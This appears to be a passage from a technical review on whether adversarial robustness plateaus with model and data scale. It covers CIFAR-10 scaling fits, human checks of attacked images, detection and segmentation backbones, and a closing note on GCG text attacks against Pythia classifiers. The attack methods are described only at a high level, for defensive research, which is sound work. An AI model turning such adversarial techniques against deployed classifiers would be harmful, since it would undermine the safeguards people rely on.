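The predicted floor on loss lies far beyond the experiments and depends on the formula used to fit the results. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three. The simplest is a power law in compute with no constant term, so its predicted loss can keep falling towards zero. At $10^{25}$ operations and an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50. The other two include a constant and put the floor for the same data at 0.55 and 0.56. The largest training run behind these fits used roughly $2.5\times10^{20}$ operations, about 40,000 times fewer than $10^{25}$. Bartoldson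 and colleagues regard the three fits as broadly in agreement, which is true for practical compute budgets, but the fits differ on whether loss has a floor.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that average attack success falls by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model parameters. This doesn't necessarily contradict the plateau, because the average covers random changes, masks, image corruptions and similar tests, none of which uses the model's gradients to search for the worst change. The fitted line would also fall below zero beyond about 35 billion parameters, so the trend can't continue indefinitely.

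### Pictures that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the attacked images to find the cause of the predicted limit. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals.

People correctly classified, on average, about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they had also recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the limit predicted by the scaling law.

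The group counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some were unrecognisable, while 39% of the invalid pictures seemed to show an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

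This supports the objection that the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball permits changes that alter what a picture shows. If a picture labelled "horse" looks like a deer after perturbation, a network that answers "deer" hasn't made the kind of mistake adversarial training is meant to prevent. The limit on robust performance then comes from the perturbation set, as the perturbation explanation predicts.

The 90% figure is still rough. Three people from the research team are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people. They misclassified about 950 of the attacked pictures. Their accuracy was about 25 points higher on the original pictures, but they still missed roughly 300 of those, so nearly a third of their errors under attack might have occurred without it. The match between the human estimate and the scaling law could also be partly luck.

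Invalid images also can't explain most of the current gap, because the network still trails people by 17 points on the images the group judged valid.

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a small change can easily redraw part of an object. A distant pedestrian in a street scene may be no larger, so an attacker might be able to redraw it too. Anyone who claims a limit on robust performance in detection or segmentation should therefore check by eye whether the attack has redrawn the small objects.

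### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues gave a statistical reason for plateaus in 2018, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They studied a simple problem in which each class has an average picture and every example is that average plus random noise.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels. The average for one class is +1 or −1 at each pixel, the average for the other class has the opposite signs, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner flips the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples into a template, and classifies a new picture by how well it matches. The attacker can shift each pixel by 0.5.

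A template learned from a single training example is mostly noise. It still classifies more than 99.9% of clean pictures correctly, because the noise largely cancels out over 10,000 pixels. But an attacker can shift each pixel in whichever direction weakens the match, and the effects of these shifts add up instead of cancelling.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
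| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in this kind of model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels (apart from a logarithmic factor), whatever the learning algorithm, even where one example is enough for clean accuracy. They also described data with two-valued pixels for which a simple thresholding step removes the extra requirement. How much more data robustness needs therefore depends on the data as well as the objective.

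The argument supports a plateau as networks grow on a fixed dataset, but not a permanent limit, since ten examples are enough in the table. The gains from synthetic images on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. It may also explain why robust ImageNet backbones help detectors and segmentation networks, which have much smaller training sets.

### When weak training looks like a size limit

Robust accuracy can also appear to stop improving with network size because the training attack is too weak. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest network in the XCiT family of image classifiers reached only 43.78% robust accuracy on ImageNet after single-step training. Training it with two attack steps raised this to 47.60%, above the next-largest network's accuracy.

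The weaker version had looked robust under a ten-step PGD attack on a subset of ImageNet, scoring 52.22% to the medium-sized network's 51.50%. Training every size with a one-step attack would have produced an apparent size limit that was caused by the training attack, as the practice explanation predicts.

### Better backbones in object detection

Li and colleagues found that a detector's robustness depended much more on its backbone than on the modules that draw the boxes. Three detectors with very different designs had similar scores under attack when they used the same robust ResNet-50. The table adds two robust versions of ConvNeXt-T, which different groups trained on ImageNet. The last row is a slightly deeper ConvNeXt-T that Li and colleagues combined with smaller detection modules. The detector scores are AP50 on MS-COCO under the classification attack at 4/255.

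| Backbone | ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, less robust | 44.4 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 28.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, more robust | 48.8 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 32.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T, deeper | not reported | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.8 |

The second and third rows give the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and differ only in adversarial pre-training. Each detector gained 2.2 to 3.1 points. For Faster R-CNN, AP50 rose by roughly half a point for each extra point of robust ImageNet accuracy, both between the first two rows and between the next two, with no sign of levelling off.

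These gains come from better backbones rather than larger ones, since ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T have similar numbers of parameters. The deeper version, whose backbone has 31.2 million parameters instead of 27.6 million, gained another 0.8 to 1.6 points. Its detection modules are smaller, so two of the three detectors have fewer parameters in total. This suggests that parameters improve robustness more in the backbone than in the detection modules, but the range of sizes is far too narrow to show whether robustness plateaus.

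Li and colleagues also tested where robustness matters within a network. They split a ResNet-50 classifier into early and late halves with about the same number of parameters, then adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. On 100 ImageNet classes, training the early half gave 38.56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 9.88% for the late half. This result fits their suggestion about why robust backbones help.

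Li and colleagues saw robust performance plateau during long training from ordinary weights. Robust initialisation gave better results, so the plateau was a limit of starting from ordinary weights, not of detection.

### Two sizes of segmentation network

In segmentation, Croce and colleagues trained UPerNet with two backbones, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the larger ConvNeXt-Small. With robust initialisation, pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC at 8/255 fell from 71.7% to 71.0% with the larger backbone, while mIoU rose from 34.6% to 36.4%. The table shows the change at every radius, in percentage points, for both kinds of initialisation. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU.

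| Radius | Ordinary weights | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.5 / +1.5 | +0.4 / +1.4 |
| 4/255 | +1.4 / +2.6 | +0.5 / +1.1 |
| 8/255 | +3.2 / +2.3 | −0.7 / +1.8 |
| 12/255 | +1.9 / −0.4 | −0.5 / +0.7 |

At a radius of 8/255, pixel accuracy might suggest that a larger backbone no longer helps, but mIoU suggests that it still does. The two metrics weight rare classes differently, so neither settles the question. All the models were trained at 4/255, and at that radius the larger backbone did better on both metrics and from both starting points.

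Even if the metrics agreed, two model sizes couldn't establish a plateau. In a plateau, clear gains give way to much smaller ones, and two sizes show only one gain. A small gain between Tiny and Small could mean that the curve was always shallow, that it has just flattened, or that it would rise again with better training. With a single run of each model, a difference of 0.7 points could also be chance.

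The larger backbone's shorter pre-training may also have hidden some of the benefit of size when training started from robust weights. Starting from ordinary weights, the larger backbone gained 3.2 points of pixel accuracy at 8/255.

The choice of network mattered much more. A PSPNet with a robust ResNet-50 backbone and the same number of attack steps and epochs reached only 50.6% pixel accuracy and 11.2% mIoU at 8/255. Scaling up only PSPNet might have led to a limit far below UPerNet's performance at its smaller size.

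### Finite edits in malware, and one size in speech

Malware detectors can become almost completely robust to a fixed list of edits, as AutoRobust did in 2024, but this doesn't guarantee any robustness to edits outside the list. False alarms also limit how robust a useful detector can be. Robustness in image classification may be limited by changes that alter an image's correct label, but this limit doesn't apply to malware.

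A score close to 100% can't show how robustness changes with model size or the amount of training data, because there is little room left to improve. To measure that, a researcher would have to allow the attacker more kinds of edits until even the best detector failed fairly often.

The adversarially trained speech recognisers that Liao and colleagues tested in 2026 were all versions of Whisper-small, so comparing them can't show whether a larger recogniser would be more robust. The 2020 experiment by Kürzinger and colleagues can't show this either, because only the smaller networks had adversarial training.

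### What a plateau claim needs

The law for CIFAR-10 has five unknown parameters even when data quality is fixed: $A$, $\alpha$, $B$, $\beta$ and $E$. Five training runs could at best fit them exactly, leaving no runs to test the formula. Training four model sizes on three amounts of data each would give twelve runs, enough for a first attempt. Each model size should be two or three times the previous one, because any curve can look flat over a narrow range.

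Backbones of every size need the same kind and amount of pre-training. The training attack has to be strong enough for the largest model, and checkpoints should be chosen by early stopping, because robust overfitting may otherwise look like a plateau. Every model should be tested with the same strong attack, such as SEA for segmentation, at the same radius, with a few repeated runs to measure chance variation.

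*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much compute text classifiers of different sizes need to reach a fixed robustness target. For Pythia, a family of language models, the target was an attack success rate below 10% under GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which pieces of text to insert. The compute needed grew as a power of model size, with exponents from 0.55 to 0.66 when one size at a time was left out of the fit. With an exponent of 0.6, a model ten times as large would need about four times as much compute for its defence.

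The fit also predicted the compute needed for the largest model without using that model's results. Any claimed plateau should have to pass the same test. No model size reached the target when training used a weaker attack that picks text at random.

If adding data improves the largest model's robust performance, the plateau came from the dataset. If a larger model trained on the largest dataset performs better, the plateau came from the model's size. If neither helps, it is worth checking whether the attacked inputs still match their labels before attributing the plateau to the training method.
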